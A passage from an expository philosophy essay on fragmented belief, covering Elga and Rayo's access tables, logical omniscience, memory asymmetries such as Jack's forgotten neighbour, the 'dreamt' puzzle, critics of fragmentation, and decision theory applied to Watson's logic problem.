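# Having information and being able to use it: fragmented belief and the prediction of behaviour

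## What it means to have information for one purpose and not another

Fragmentation is the view in the philosophy of mind that different parts of what someone believes guide different actions, so that a person can have a fact ready for one task and be unable to use it for another. Philosophers have mostly treated a person's beliefs as a single body that guides everything the person does. Fragmentation bears on decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what someone believes and wants, because its standard form assigns each person only one set of beliefs.

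Even a phone book can contain information that is usable for one purpose and not another. In the early 1980s, before anyone could search telephone numbers online, computer hackers prized the reverse phone book, which listed entries by number instead of name. A hacker who hoped to talk a secret out of whoever answered at a certain number would first look up the person's name, then use it on the call to win their trust. The ordinary phone book for the same neighbourhood contained the same listings, but it was no use to him because he would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find out who had the number 545-3899.

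In *Fragmentation and information access*, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019) use the two books to introduce the thesis that a list of the information a person has cannot account for what that person does unless it also specifies the conditions under which each piece is accessible, meaning immediately available. The owner of an ordinary directory could find out who has the number 545-3899 if he had a free weekend, but the name is not accessible to him. Elga and Rayo note that designers of computer databases face the same problem, since arranging data to make one kind of query fast often makes another kind slow.

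"Information" also has a special sense here. In everyday English, saying that someone has information suggests that the information is correct. Elga and Rayo count false information as information too, because truth plays no part in the explanations they are after. A caller who relies on a directory will dial the number printed there even if it is a misprint, so anyone who wants to predict what he will dial needs to know what is on the page.

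### The single body of belief

Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) uses the phrase to sum up the view that fragmentation opposes, on which each person has one map at any given time and steers by it in everything. This map and the person's desires together determine what she does. For example, someone who thinks that it is raining will take an umbrella if she would rather stay dry. Rohit Parikh uses this example in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (2007) to make the point that a choice reveals a belief only to an observer who also knows the preference. On the one-map view, beliefs are what Egan calls "always on", meaning that whatever information shapes one piece of a person's deliberate behaviour can shape all the rest.

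Many philosophers use the possible-worlds model to make this picture exact. A possible world is a way things could be, specified in every detail. The content of a belief is the set of worlds in which the belief is true. For example, the content of the belief that it is raining in Lima is the set of all worlds in which it is raining in Lima. A person's whole state of belief is also a set of worlds, B, made up of the worlds the person has not ruled out. The person believes P when P is true in every world in B, or in symbols, B ⊆ P.

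Closure, the principle that whoever believes something also believes everything it entails, follows directly. Suppose that P entails Q. Then Q is true in every world where P is true, so P ⊆ Q. If the person believes P, then B ⊆ P. Therefore B ⊆ Q, so the person also believes Q, however long the proof from P to Q is.

The possible-worlds model also implies logical omniscience, meaning that everybody believes every truth of logic, including those nobody has ever written down. A truth of logic holds in every possible world, so the set of worlds in which it is true includes B no matter what B contains. The same goes for mathematics if mathematical truths hold in every world, as most philosophers suppose. Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of first-year students who accept the basic axioms of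 arithmetic. Those axioms plausibly entail Fermat's Last Theorem, so on this model the students already believe the theorem, even though mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* (2026) that the evidence against omniscience consists of things people say and do. For example, a man remarks that he doesn't know the 12th digit of pi, or complains about his change when he has miscounted it. Nobody observes a set of worlds inside another person, so the problem with the model is that it leads us to expect different behaviour.

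Robert Stalnaker, who defended the model in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, knew all of this and kept the model because of what he took a belief to be. As Bjerring and Tang explain, he thought of the belief that P as a state that a creature is in, when conditions are good, only if P is true, and because P is true or because of something that entails P. A fuel gauge has states of roughly this kind. When it works, the needle points to a quarter because the tank is a quarter full. But a tank that is a quarter full is also less than half full, so a gauge can't track the first fact without tracking the second. Closure therefore follows from Stalnaker's account of belief itself, and the set of worlds is a convenient way to write down what the state tracks.

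Tracking the world is not enough to make a state a belief, since a fuel gauge tracks the fuel level and has no beliefs. The state must also combine with desires to guide action, and Stalnaker wanted this requirement to cover every creature that acts. Stalnaker's *The Problem of Deduction* (2012), a reprint of a chapter from his 1984 book, takes the pattern of belief and desire that explains the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children and extends it to inquiry. Representing beliefs as sets of possible worlds suits this aim, because a dog can rule out possibilities without having sentences. Parikh works out a version of the idea. A dog that digs for a bone has a plan, and an observer can credit the dog with believing whatever is true in all the normal situations in which the plan would work. Beliefs of this sort are automatically closed under logical consequence, and Parikh remarks that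 it is odd for creatures without language to have no difficulty with logical omniscience.

He adds an important restriction, which is that closure holds only within a single short plan. Someone may drive a colleague to the airport for a two-week trip to Europe, forget, and then arrange a meeting three days later that the colleague has to attend. Each plan makes sense on its own, but no single view of where the colleague is makes sense of both.

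### From one map to an atlas

David Lewis had proposed a general account of such cases in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), a paper mainly about logic. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. People, encyclopedias and databases often contradict themselves, yet nobody concludes that a person with two conflicting beliefs believes everything. Some logicians wanted to weaken the rules of inference to deal with this. Lewis thought the rules could stay as they were, and suggested that the way people store or use their beliefs keeps contradictions under control. His own beliefs about the direction of a street and a railway had once been inconsistent, and he wrote that "different fragments came into action in different situations".

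A fragment, in Lewis's sense, is an internally consistent body of belief that guides a person some of the time. He was inclined to think that each fragment contains all the classical consequences of its contents. He denied that a person's beliefs must also include the consequences of premises from different fragments. If one fragment contains "the bank shuts at noon on Saturdays" and another contains "today is Saturday", there may be no fragment that contains "the bank shuts at noon today".

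Stalnaker arrived at the idea of fragmented belief by thinking about mathematics. In *Inquiry* he had argued that when people seem ignorant of a necessary truth, they are really ignorant of a fact about words, namely that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. He then saw that this explanation was incomplete. A student of logic may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the system's rules lead only from truths to truths. Those are also facts about words, so by closure she would know that every theorem of the system expresses a truth, which no student knows. Stalnaker's solution, which Bjerring and Tang quote, was to allow that a person might be "in two stable belief states" at the same time, each of which shows itself in different kinds of situation. The person has both states throughout, rather than wavering between them, and what the student knows about the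 axioms and the rules may be divided between the two. By 1991 Stalnaker was writing that people can represent information in a way that makes it accessible for some purposes and inaccessible for others, and Elga and Rayo adopted these terms from him.

Egan argues that the problem can't be solved by the simpler method of keeping a single body of belief and giving up closure, so that a person can believe the axioms without believing the theorem. The phone book example supports him. With an ordinary directory, the caller can find a certain woman's number from her name, but he can't find her name from her number, 545-3899. Even without closure, a single list of his beliefs must either include the fact that she has that number or leave it out. If the list includes the fact, we will wrongly expect him to be able to name her from her number, and if it doesn't, we will wrongly expect him to be unable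 to find her number from her name.

Egan compares a person's beliefs to an atlas, an image he borrows from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. The person has several maps and steers by one or another of them. Egan adds that listing the maps is not enough, because two people could have the same maps but use them on opposite occasions, and so behave quite differently. A description of someone's beliefs therefore has to pair each map with the behaviour it guides.

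### Access tables

Elga and Rayo supply such a pairing. Their general method, which they call indexing, describes a mental state relative to conditions instead of with one list of information. An elicitation condition is a type of situation or task in which the agent must answer or act, such as having a name and needing the number that goes with it. An access table pairs each elicitation condition with the information accessible under it, and each pair is a row.

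Here is the table for a caller holding an ordinary phone book, assuming that 545-3899 belongs to an M. Castro and that a quick look at the right page counts as immediate. It describes the caller rather than the book, because only the caller makes choices.

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under it |
|---|---|
| Has the name "M. Castro", needs the number | M. Castro's number is 545-3899 |
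| Has the number 545-3899, needs the name | Nothing relevant |

For a caller with the reverse phone book, the entries in the right-hand column swap places. The two tables differ even though both phone books contain the same listings.

So far the right-hand column holds plain facts, which the caller either has or lacks. A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021), puts a credence function on each row. A credence function assigns degrees of belief, from 0 for "certainly not" to 1 for "certainly", and obeys the rules of probability. In the paper's version, it assigns these numbers to sets of possible worlds. The set of all worlds gets 1, no set gets less than 0, and when two sets have no world in common, the number for the two together is the sum of their separate numbers. So if P entails Q, Q never gets a lower number than P, and anything true in all worlds gets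 1. These are the exact probabilistic counterparts of closure and omniscience, so a decision theorist who gives each person one credence function faces the same problem as a philosopher who gives each person one set of worlds.

With the table in place, Elga and Rayo can say how a person with fragmented beliefs ought to choose. Under condition c, the agent should maximise expected utility by the credence function on row c. In its simplest form the calculation for an action a is

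EU(a) = Σ P_c(w) × u(a, w)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, P_c(w) is the credence that row c gives to w, and u(a, w) measures how good it would be for the agent to have done a if w is the actual world.

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. A caller has 545-3899 in front of her and can either open with "Ms Castro?" or ask whom she is speaking to. Using the right name has a utility of 10 for her, using a wrong one has a utility of −5, and asking has a utility of 2 whoever picks up. If she owns the ordinary directory, the row for this condition might give a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the number is Castro's. The expected utility of opening with the name is then about −5, so she should ask. If she owns the reverse directory, her utilities are the same, but the credence on that row might be 0.99. The expected utility of opening with the name is then 9.85, so she should use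 it.

An agent whose table has only one row has the same credence function for every occasion, so the rule reduces to the ordinary rule of decision theory. Elga and Rayo therefore present their rule as a generalisation, with the perfectly coherent agent as a special case. Because the credence function on each row is coherent, the rule also preserves Stalnaker's claim that all of a person's actions may be rational, each in the light of some coherent view of the world, even if no one view guides them all. Elga and Rayo use the example of a man with a few seconds to solve a hard logic problem to ask how much logic each row must contain. They note that desires could be fragmented in the same way, with a separate measure of value on each row.

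If a theorist adds a new row for every occasion on which the agent does anything, the table will fit any possible behaviour and so explain none of it. Egan raises this worry about fragmented models in general. He argues that some possible behaviour ought to count against treating the agent as moved by beliefs at all. He also shows why the rows can't be too few or too simple. People sometimes do two things at once on conflicting information, so a row's condition must name the task as well as the time and place.

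Elga and Rayo answer that the conditions should be fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to remain a reasonably systematic description of them. This is more a standard for judging tables than a method for constructing them, and two sensible theorists might apply it to the same person and produce tables with different rows. Elga and Rayo accept this. They say that one might hold that there is a single correct table for each person, or treat a table as a model to keep or discard depending on how useful it is.

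### What a table does not claim

An access table, as Elga and Rayo intend it, specifies what information an agent has and under which conditions. It is neutral about the mental machinery responsible, so its rows should not be read as compartments in the head. Elga and Rayo compare this to the ordinary use of credences. A forecaster can have a credence of 1/3 that it will rain tomorrow without having a sentence about rain somewhere in her brain with the number 1/3 attached. This neutrality is also useful in practice. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of aliens of very different species, and point out that we might want to say that two of the drinkers have the same information for the same purpose, however little their brains have in common.

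Schwarz wants a theory of this kind, one that drops the assumption of instant access without committing to how a particular mind stores information, but he is not sure one is possible. He finds fragmentation promising but crude. In a typical case, a person can put two or three of the relevant facts together and act on the result, and fails only when there are seven or eight. He knows of no fragmentation model that explains the difference. The details of storage and retrieval may matter too much for a theory to stay neutral about them.

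Elga and Rayo also distinguish rows from beliefs. They do not follow Lewis, who counted something as true according to a person's beliefs whenever at least one fragment contained it. If we applied that test to rows, someone whose rows conflict would be confident of both a claim and its negation. If we instead required every row to agree, people would lose most of the beliefs we credit them with, because nearly any fact can slip someone's mind under some condition. A person who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to look there when she wants one, offer one to a thirsty guest, and be surprised if the shelf is empty. Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb is that we may ascribe the belief to her if her table as a whole predicts enough of this.

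Accessible information need not have been stored beforehand, either. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Parikh. Some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. A theorist who wants to predict behaviour can treat information the same way. Hardly anyone remembers learning that 4,117 is larger than 12, but anyone who can count will say so at once, so the information belongs on the row for that question. The product of the two numbers does not belong on the row of someone who needs a minute with a pencil to work it out, even if she is sure to get it right.

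## A forgotten name and a word puzzle: information held but not recalled

Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows her, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. When someone asks who lives in 23-H, he says he knows this one but can't recall the name. Elga and Rayo use Jack to show that a memory can be like a phone book, which is easy to search by name but hard to search by address. He could redirect a letter with her name on it, but he couldn't go to her door and greet her by name.

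His access table looks like the table for a caller with an ordinary directory:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible under it |
|---|---|
| Has the name, needs the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Has the apartment, needs the name | Nothing relevant |

A sceptic could say of the phone book that the information belongs to the book and not to the caller. That reply is no use here, because everything Jack needs is in his own memory. (Language models show a similar asymmetry when people put questions to them in reverse, as a later section describes.)

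In a related case from Egan, Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. Asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. Asked whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." This is the familiar difference between recall and recognition. Egan asks what credence Lucille had that the name was Gretl before she was asked either question. If it was 0.95, she should have answered the open question. If it was 0.05, with the rest spread over other names, she should have hesitated when she heard "Gretl". A credence of 0.5 doesn't predict either answer, since she would then have offered Gretl as her best guess to the open question and sounded unsure when someone suggested it.

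Lucille can tell the right name from a wrong one, so she must have had some information about it before the conversation. The yes-or-no question might also be evidence, because people who ask whether a child's name was Gretl often have a reason for picking that name. But if that explained her answer, a question about Heidi should also make her more confident of Heidi, whereas she would presumably just say no.

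### One sentence with two blanks

Elga and Rayo use the example of Jack to argue that any theory needs elicitation conditions, or something very like them. They start with the ordinary notion of belief and a simple rule for predicting answers. The rule is that someone who believes a claim should be able to fill in a blank in a sentence that expresses it. For example, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can complete "Paris is the capital of ___", and someone who believes that Rome is the capital of Italy can complete "___ is the capital of Italy". The rule works so often that it is easy to overlook.

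Now give Jack these two sentences, in separate exams, because the first has the answer to the second printed in it:

(1) The name of the person in apartment ___ is Beatrice Ogden.

(2) The name of the person in apartment 23-H is ___.

Jack passes the exam with only (1) and fails the exam with only (2). But the two completed sentences are the same, so the rule implies that he can fill in both blanks if he believes what the sentence expresses, and neither if he doesn't. We could weaken the rule so that a believer can fill in at least one of the blanks, but then we couldn't use it to predict which exam Jack will pass.

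The most direct solution is to say that Jack believes the claim relative to question (1) but not relative to question (2). Elga and Rayo accept this, since it is a form of indexing. Several philosophers have built theories of belief on a similar idea. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, argues that how beliefs guide choices depends on the questions they address as well as the information in them. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, describe the general approach as treating belief as a relation between a person, a question and an answer, rather than between a person and a proposition. They argue that it solves some problems of logical omniscience but faces other, closely related ones. In *Idle Questions*, they add that Hoek's version ties belief to action too rigidly. Philosophers on either side of these disputes about how to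 index beliefs can agree that Jack's beliefs need an index of some kind.

Another possible solution appeals to modes of presentation, which philosophers of language use to explain how someone can believe that the Morning Star is bright but doubt that the Evening Star is, although both are Venus. A person may believe a proposition under one way of thinking of it and not under another. Perhaps Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H when he thinks of it as a fact about her, but not when he thinks of it as a fact about the apartment. Elga and Rayo reply that a proposition under a mode of presentation can be treated as a pair of the proposition and a condition under which someone might access it. The condition then indexes what is believed rather than the believing, a difference they think has no theoretical significance.

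This is fair as long as the theory is meant to predict what Jack will write in the exam. If a theory explains modes of presentation without reference to when a person can use the information, it will need a further rule to get from the mode of presentation to the answer, and that rule will have to mention the two questions or something that stands in for them. The same applies if we say that Jack has a belief about the exam itself, that the right answer to (1) is "23-H", but lacks the matching belief about (2). This predicts his answers correctly, but only because each belief now includes a description of the question it helps to answer.

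Some philosophers might prefer to say that beliefs come and go. On this view, Jack doesn't believe that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden before anyone asks him anything. Question (1) causes him to believe it, and question (2) doesn't. Elga and Rayo ask what it was about Jack's earlier state of mind that made the answer come so quickly. If the answer is "nothing", the theory leaves Jack's memory out of his mental state, and implies that, while they are both asleep, he and a man who moved in this morning are in the same mental state as far as Beatrice Ogden is concerned. Few people would accept that, and Elga and Rayo call the resulting notion of a mental state impoverished.

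We would still need an index if we said that a memory becomes a belief only when the person recalls it. On that view, Jack had the memory all along and acquired the belief when he read question (1). A description of his mind must then specify which memories he will recall under which conditions, or we can't use it to predict which exam he passes. The index now applies to recall instead of belief. Elga and Rayo conclude that a state of mind can be indexed in many ways and that it is hard to see how to avoid indexing altogether.

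### How much counts as indexing?

"Indexing" now covers beliefs relative to questions, propositions under modes of presentation, beliefs about answers, memories that only sometimes surface, and even the views of people who reject fragmentation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that we should explain limited access by how a system transforms its representations, without dividing the system's beliefs into fragments. But it still defines access relative to a condition and a purpose. A system has access to information i, in condition c, for the purpose of producing behaviour b, if the system is disposed in c to make b depend on i. Behaviour b depends on i when b would happen if i were true and wouldn't happen if i were false.

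Jack meets this definition when he has the name, but not when he has only the apartment number. When he has the name, what he writes on the envelope depends on where Beatrice Ogden lives. If she had lived in 9-C and he had learned that instead, he would have written "9-C". When he has only the apartment number, he groans whatever her name is.

Even though an opponent of fragments also indexes, the thesis still excludes the view that we can predict what a person will do from their desires and a single list of their beliefs, or a single credence function. That view is false because people sometimes fail to recall relevant information, which is an ordinary fact about them. It would be true of a creature whose every memory came to mind whenever it was relevant. Such a creature's access table would have one row, and we could describe its beliefs without mentioning conditions.

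Indexing may not be indispensable. The statement that a phone book's listings are in alphabetical order by name doesn't mention callers, questions or purposes, but anyone can use it to work out which look-ups will be quick. Similarly, a psychologist might say that Jack's memory contains an association from the name to the apartment but none from the apartment to the name. This description determines which blanks Jack can fill without pairing any information with an elicitation condition.

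Elga and Rayo could respond that the psychologist's description counts as indexing because it settles what is accessible under each condition. They ask for no more than that in their introduction. But by this standard, every theory that correctly predicts Jack's exam results is indexed, and nobody could deny that we need indexing. If indexing instead requires explicit pairs of conditions and information, as in an access table, the claim that we need it is substantive, but the psychologist's description seems to do without it. The argument from Jack therefore shows that a single list is inadequate, but not that we should replace it with a table.

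### A word that ends in "MT"

Is there an English word that ends in "MT"? Most people need a while to find one, and it is worth trying before reading on.

The answer is "dreamt". Before you saw the question, you knew that "dreamt" was an English word and how to spell it. If somebody had told you that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT", you might well have thought, "I knew that already." That information is enough to answer the question, so Elga and Rayo raise what they call a metapuzzle: if you already had it, why didn't you answer immediately?

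Both the puzzle and the "I knew that already" argument come from Lawrence Powers, whose article *Knowledge by Deduction* (1978) used the word "deny". Philosophers have used similar examples ever since. Mark Crimmins used the sentence "Do geese see God?", which reads the same backwards. Anyone who can read it has the information needed to notice this, but many people don't notice until someone tells them.

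Elga and Rayo's own solution is that the information becomes accessible for a new purpose. Before you solve the puzzle, you can use it to spell "dreamt" in a letter or to answer a direct question about the word. You are like an ordinary dictionary, which contains "dreamt" but is little help in finding words that end in "MT". When you solve the puzzle, you can also use the information to answer whether any English word ends in "MT". They suggest that some "Aha!" moments are changes of this kind.

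We should expect gaps like this in any mind with a large memory and little time to search it. In the later paper, Elga and Rayo cite Christopher Cherniak, who pointed out in 1983 that a creature organised like us constantly has to find the few memories that bear on its situation. It can't search its whole memory, so it needs short cuts, which turn up different memories in different circumstances. Lucille's case suggests that learning is patchy for similar reasons. She presumably heard the name Gretl when she watched the film, and Egan notes that if new information always reached every fragment, she could use the name for any purpose. It would then be a mystery how anybody's beliefs became fragmented.

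Elga and Rayo acknowledge that some philosophers will say the solver learned something new, as well as gaining access to information already held. They doubt it, but leave the argument for elsewhere. The disagreement is partly about the possible-worlds model, in which belief is closed under entailment. If you already believed that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T, then by closure you already believed that some English word ends in "MT", and the answer to the puzzle adds nothing to what you believed.

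A philosopher who distinguishes beliefs more finely can resist this conclusion. On that view, the belief that "dreamt" ends in "MT" is different from the general belief that some word ends in "MT". The solver may have had the belief about "dreamt" for years and inferred the general one a moment ago. The "I knew that already" argument doesn't refute this, because it concerns an announcement about "dreamt". If the excited person had said only that there is an English word ending in "MT", most of us would not have replied that we knew that already. Elga and Rayo can reply that this announcement leaves us stuck because it doesn't bring "dreamt" to mind.

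The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the solver does learn something by inference. The inference is a single easy step from a premise she already had, so it can't be what took her two minutes. She spent that time coming up with the word. To explain this, those who think she gained new information must also say that the premise was in her mind but not available for this task. The metapuzzle therefore supports the distinction between having information and having access to it, whoever is right about what she learned.

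Philosophers of mind have had a similar argument about Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact. If she does, the physical facts were not all the facts. One well-known reply is that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new information. Elga and Rayo note the resemblance, and Rayo pursued it in *The Construction of Logical Space* (2013).

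To make their solution precise, Elga and Rayo imagine two people working on a crossword. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, and both would use it without hesitation in an essay. One fills in the missing letters in front of "MT". The other scratches his head and leaves the squares blank. His table, abridged, looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
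|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, "dreamt" salient | High |
| Working on the puzzle, "dreamt" not salient | Low |

A word is salient when the person is attending to it. The low credence looks strange, since the man would be astonished to hear that he doubted whether "dreamt" was a word. But no question or bet about "dreamt" could reveal the doubt, because it would draw his attention to the word and so move him to the other row. The only sign of his low credence is that he leaves the squares blank.

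A more serious worry about this table is that the person who solved the puzzle could have exactly the same two rows, since she too can't fill in the squares until "dreamt" crosses her mind. If so, the difference between them is that the word came to her and not to him. The table shows what happens once the word has come, but we can't use it to predict who will think of it.

### The charge of redescription

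Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks that all talk of fragments is empty in this way. His main example is a man with inconsistent beliefs about the layout of his town, but the argument also applies to Jack. Norby looks for a law connecting a fragmented person's beliefs with his behaviour. The natural candidate is that someone who believes p will be disposed to act as if p is true whenever the fragment that contains p is active. As far as Norby can see, a fragment is active when it is guiding the person's behaviour, which means that the person is disposed to act as if its contents are true. The law then reduces to the claim that people are disposed to act as if p is true when they are disposed to act as if p is true.

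The fragmentationist could replace "active" with the conditions under which a memory comes back, as psychologists discover them. Cognitive scientists do use the word "activation" substantively, because they try to find out what causes it. Norby responds that we could then predict behaviour from these discoveries alone, without needing to mention fragments.

He also doubts that the discoveries will look like fragments. How easily a person recalls something depends on how recently and how often she has recalled it before, and on what cues are around. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may get it from the first three letters, "Sal". A picture of an octopus can remind a person of what she knows about octopuses but not spiders, even if a single memory system holds all her information about animals. Grouping information by what comes to mind together would therefore cut across the divisions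 that psychologists have found.

A weaker law says only that someone who believes p will act as if p is true in *some* circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I let it pass and go on talking about the man with the gold tooth. In this conversation I act as if the tooth is gold without believing that it is.

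Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reach a similar verdict from a different position. They accept fragmentation and think of fragments as separate stores of mental representations. A person can hold two inconsistent beliefs because the beliefs are stored separately and retrieved at different times. They object that Elga, Egan and Rayo's version of fragmentation has no such stores and so restates the data without explaining them, though they grant that this partly reflects a difference in method. Elga and Rayo cite both papers, along with Hoek's 2019 dissertation, for the worry that a table with very finely divided conditions is only a laundry list of specific dispositions.

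In his *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan points out that the worry gets worse if desires are fragmented too, because the theorist can then adjust desires as well as beliefs to fit whatever a person does. Suppose Jack passes Beatrice Ogden's door without greeting her by name. Two different tables fit this behaviour, one with a row on which he lacks the name and another on which he has the name but no wish to be friendly in corridors.

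Some of these objections don't apply to access tables, whether or not they work against other views. Elga and Rayo don't claim that rows match divisions in the brain, so it isn't a problem for them if cues don't line up with memory systems. They also don't define belief by what appears on a single row. The question of when to say that a person with a divided state believes something comes up again with people who act on conflicting pictures of the world. The gold tooth is also less of a problem once we take desires into account. I talk as I do because I want to hear about the hat. If you offered to sell me the tooth during the same conversation, I wouldn't pay the price of gold, so the row for that conversation should include the information that the tooth isn't gold.

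The law is not circular, because an observer can identify the situation "has the name, needs the apartment" before finding out how Jack gets on in it. The row can therefore turn out to be wrong, unlike a law about whatever fragment happens to be active. One row also covers many behaviours when combined with different desires. If Jack wants to be helpful, he will send a courier with a parcel for Beatrice Ogden to 23-H. If he owes her money and wants to avoid her, seeing her name on a list of noise complaints will lead him to stay away from 23-H. A bare list of dispositions would need a separate entry for each of these behaviours.

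The crossword table does less well on this test. If an experimenter makes "dreamt" salient by asking a question about it, the row yields a prediction that could turn out false. But if our only evidence that the word was salient to someone is that she solved the puzzle, explaining her success by its salience is as empty as Norby says.

### Jack's table, too coarse and too fine

Elga and Rayo's defence against the laundry list is the balance described in the previous section, between covering as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible and keeping the description systematic. Some invented figures show how far this goes. Suppose that over a year people ask Jack about his neighbour on 40 occasions. On 20 of them they give her name and want the apartment, and he always answers. On the other 20 they give the apartment and want the name. He fails 17 times, and the other three times,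 when the person adds that the name begins with B, he gets it. Here is how several versions of his table would do:

| Version of Jack's table | Occasions it gets right, out of 40 | Prediction for the next person who has the name and wants the apartment |
|---|---|---|
| One row, with the fact on it | 23 | Jack answers |
| One row, left blank | 17 | Jack fails |
| Two rows, one for each direction | 37 | Jack answers |
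| Three rows, with a separate row for the hint | 40 | Jack answers |
| Forty rows, one for each occasion | 40 | None |

The single-row versions are too coarse, and they fail in the same way that the simple theory of belief failed with the two exams. The forty-row version is too fine. It gets every past occasion right because somebody copied each result into it, but it can't predict what Jack will do next, because the next occasion has no row. The three-row version also gets every past occasion right, with far fewer rows, and it does make a prediction. On any sensible way of weighing coverage against system, it beats the forty-row version. So weighing the two does exclude the laundry list, and the objection fails against tables whose conditions are general enough to come up again.

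Choosing between two rows and three is harder. The third row gives three more correct results, but whether that justifies adding it depends on how much we value having fewer rows. Statisticians face a similar choice when they decide how many parameters to put in a model, and they have explicit penalties for adding one. Elga and Rayo don't supply a penalty for adding rows. We could also go beyond three rows, because somebody could give Jack the first two letters, or mention that he spoke to her yesterday. Recency and practice, which are on Norby's list of what affects recall, come in degrees, so there is no natural place to stop adding rows. A psychologist would probably abandon rows and describe how the chance of recall varies with each factor.

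How much this matters depends on whether we are realists, who think that Jack has one correct table, or treat the table as a model. Elga and Rayo suggest that a realist might find the correct table by adapting what David Lewis called radical interpretation, which works out a person's beliefs and desires by asking which ones make the best sense of all the other facts about him. The demands for coverage and for system would be among the rules for deciding what makes the best sense. Such a realist needs to know how much an extra row counts against a table, because the right table may depend on it. The alternative is a modest realism, which admits that in some cases there is no fact about whether Jack has two rows or three.

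For a theorist who treats the table as a model, the two demands are only advice. A caretaker who wants to know whether Jack can help with misdirected post needs only two rows, while a doctor testing his memory will want the row for hints and probably several more. This fits Elga and Rayo's remark in the later paper that different theoretical contexts might call for different tables, though they leave open whether those tables would fit together into one big one. Treating the table as a model seems the easier of the two views to defend, since the lack of a fixed rule for how much an extra row counts against a table is not a serious problem if the answer can vary with the table's purpose.

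Elga and Rayo say that a theory can explain facts by showing that they are instances of a pattern. Jack's two-row table does that, but it doesn't tell us why the pattern holds. Egan calls the question of how to constrain fragmented models urgent and still open, and mentions another approach, which is to require the fragments to correspond in some way to how the person's mind actually stores representations. That would bring the model closer to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want, but Elga and Rayo would lose the neutrality about mental mechanisms that lets them compare very different creatures.

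Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a case in which the difference matters. A man gradually loses a name over his life. At first he can't always recall it, and later he no longer recognises it when he hears it. They ask whether the representation is gone from his memory or still there but out of reach, and they think tests with different cues could often settle this. But suppose that no question or cue brings the name back for either of two men, and that only one of them still has it stored. Their tables are blank in all the same places. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the two men will say tomorrow, but it does matter to a doctor deciding whether to attempt a treatment.

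## Watson's logic problem: being competent at logic without knowing every consequence

Unlike Jack, who can't recall a name he was once told, John Watson needs an answer that nobody has ever told him, although logic alone settles it. In a story from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty gives Watson a logic problem and threatens to set off a bomb unless he answers correctly by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians take hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within easy reach. Reading the note would take slightly more effort than answering without it.

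It is obviously reasonable for Watson to read the note, but standard decision theory implies that it isn't. The theory gives him a single credence function, which assigns 1 to every logical truth, including the solution to Moriarty's problem. Suppose that the answer is either yes or no, that an explosion has a utility of −1,000, and that reaching for the note reduces utility by 1. If Watson is already certain of the right answer, answering straight away has an expected utility of 0 and reading the note has one of −1, so he should leave the note alone. If his credence in each answer is 0.5, as it would be for most of us, answering straight away has an expected utility of −500, so he should read the note.

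Some philosophers would reply that the theory describes an ideally rational person and that Watson falls short of the ideal. Elga and Rayo answer that reading the note is still, in a sense, the smart thing for someone with Watson's limited abilities to do, and they want a decision theory that captures that sense. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, goes further and denies that a perfectly rational person must be logically omniscient. A theorist may ignore the limits on human memory and speed, as a physicist ignores friction, but the convenience of doing so is no reason to believe an absurd result. And someone who follows every rule of rationality may still think slowly, because none of those rules requires anyone to calculate faster.

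David Christensen defended the ideal of logical omniscience with the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Kelly is plainly irrational, and Christensen thought that removing every lapse of this kind would lead to logical omniscience. Dogramaci thinks this generalises too quickly. He takes from Gilbert Harman the idea that people shouldn't clutter their minds with consequences that don't matter to them, such as that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. Kelly has to draw her conclusion because she ought to care whether she is in danger, and because it is one easy step away. Watson cares deeply about his answer, so he can be excused for missing it only if it is too far from what he already knows.

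### Short steps and long chains

The simplest way to allow for Watson's ignorance is to stop requiring his credences to be coherent. We could let him assign a credence to each sentence separately, so that two logically equivalent sentences can get different credences. He can then have a low credence in the sentence that gives the solution, and the theory will recommend the note.

But this allows too much. Someone who understands the word "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. So we want a rule that makes people respect the obvious entailments and leaves them free to miss the others. Elga and Rayo prove that a single credence function can't follow such a rule. Let q(A) be a person's credence in the sentence A, and say that q respects the entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). Now take a proof in which each of the sentences A1, A2, ..., An obviously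 entails the next. If q respects every step, then

q(A1) ≤ q(A2) ≤ ... ≤ q(An)

and therefore q(A1) ≤ q(An). So q also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, which may be far from obvious, since mathematicians reach surprising theorems by obvious steps.

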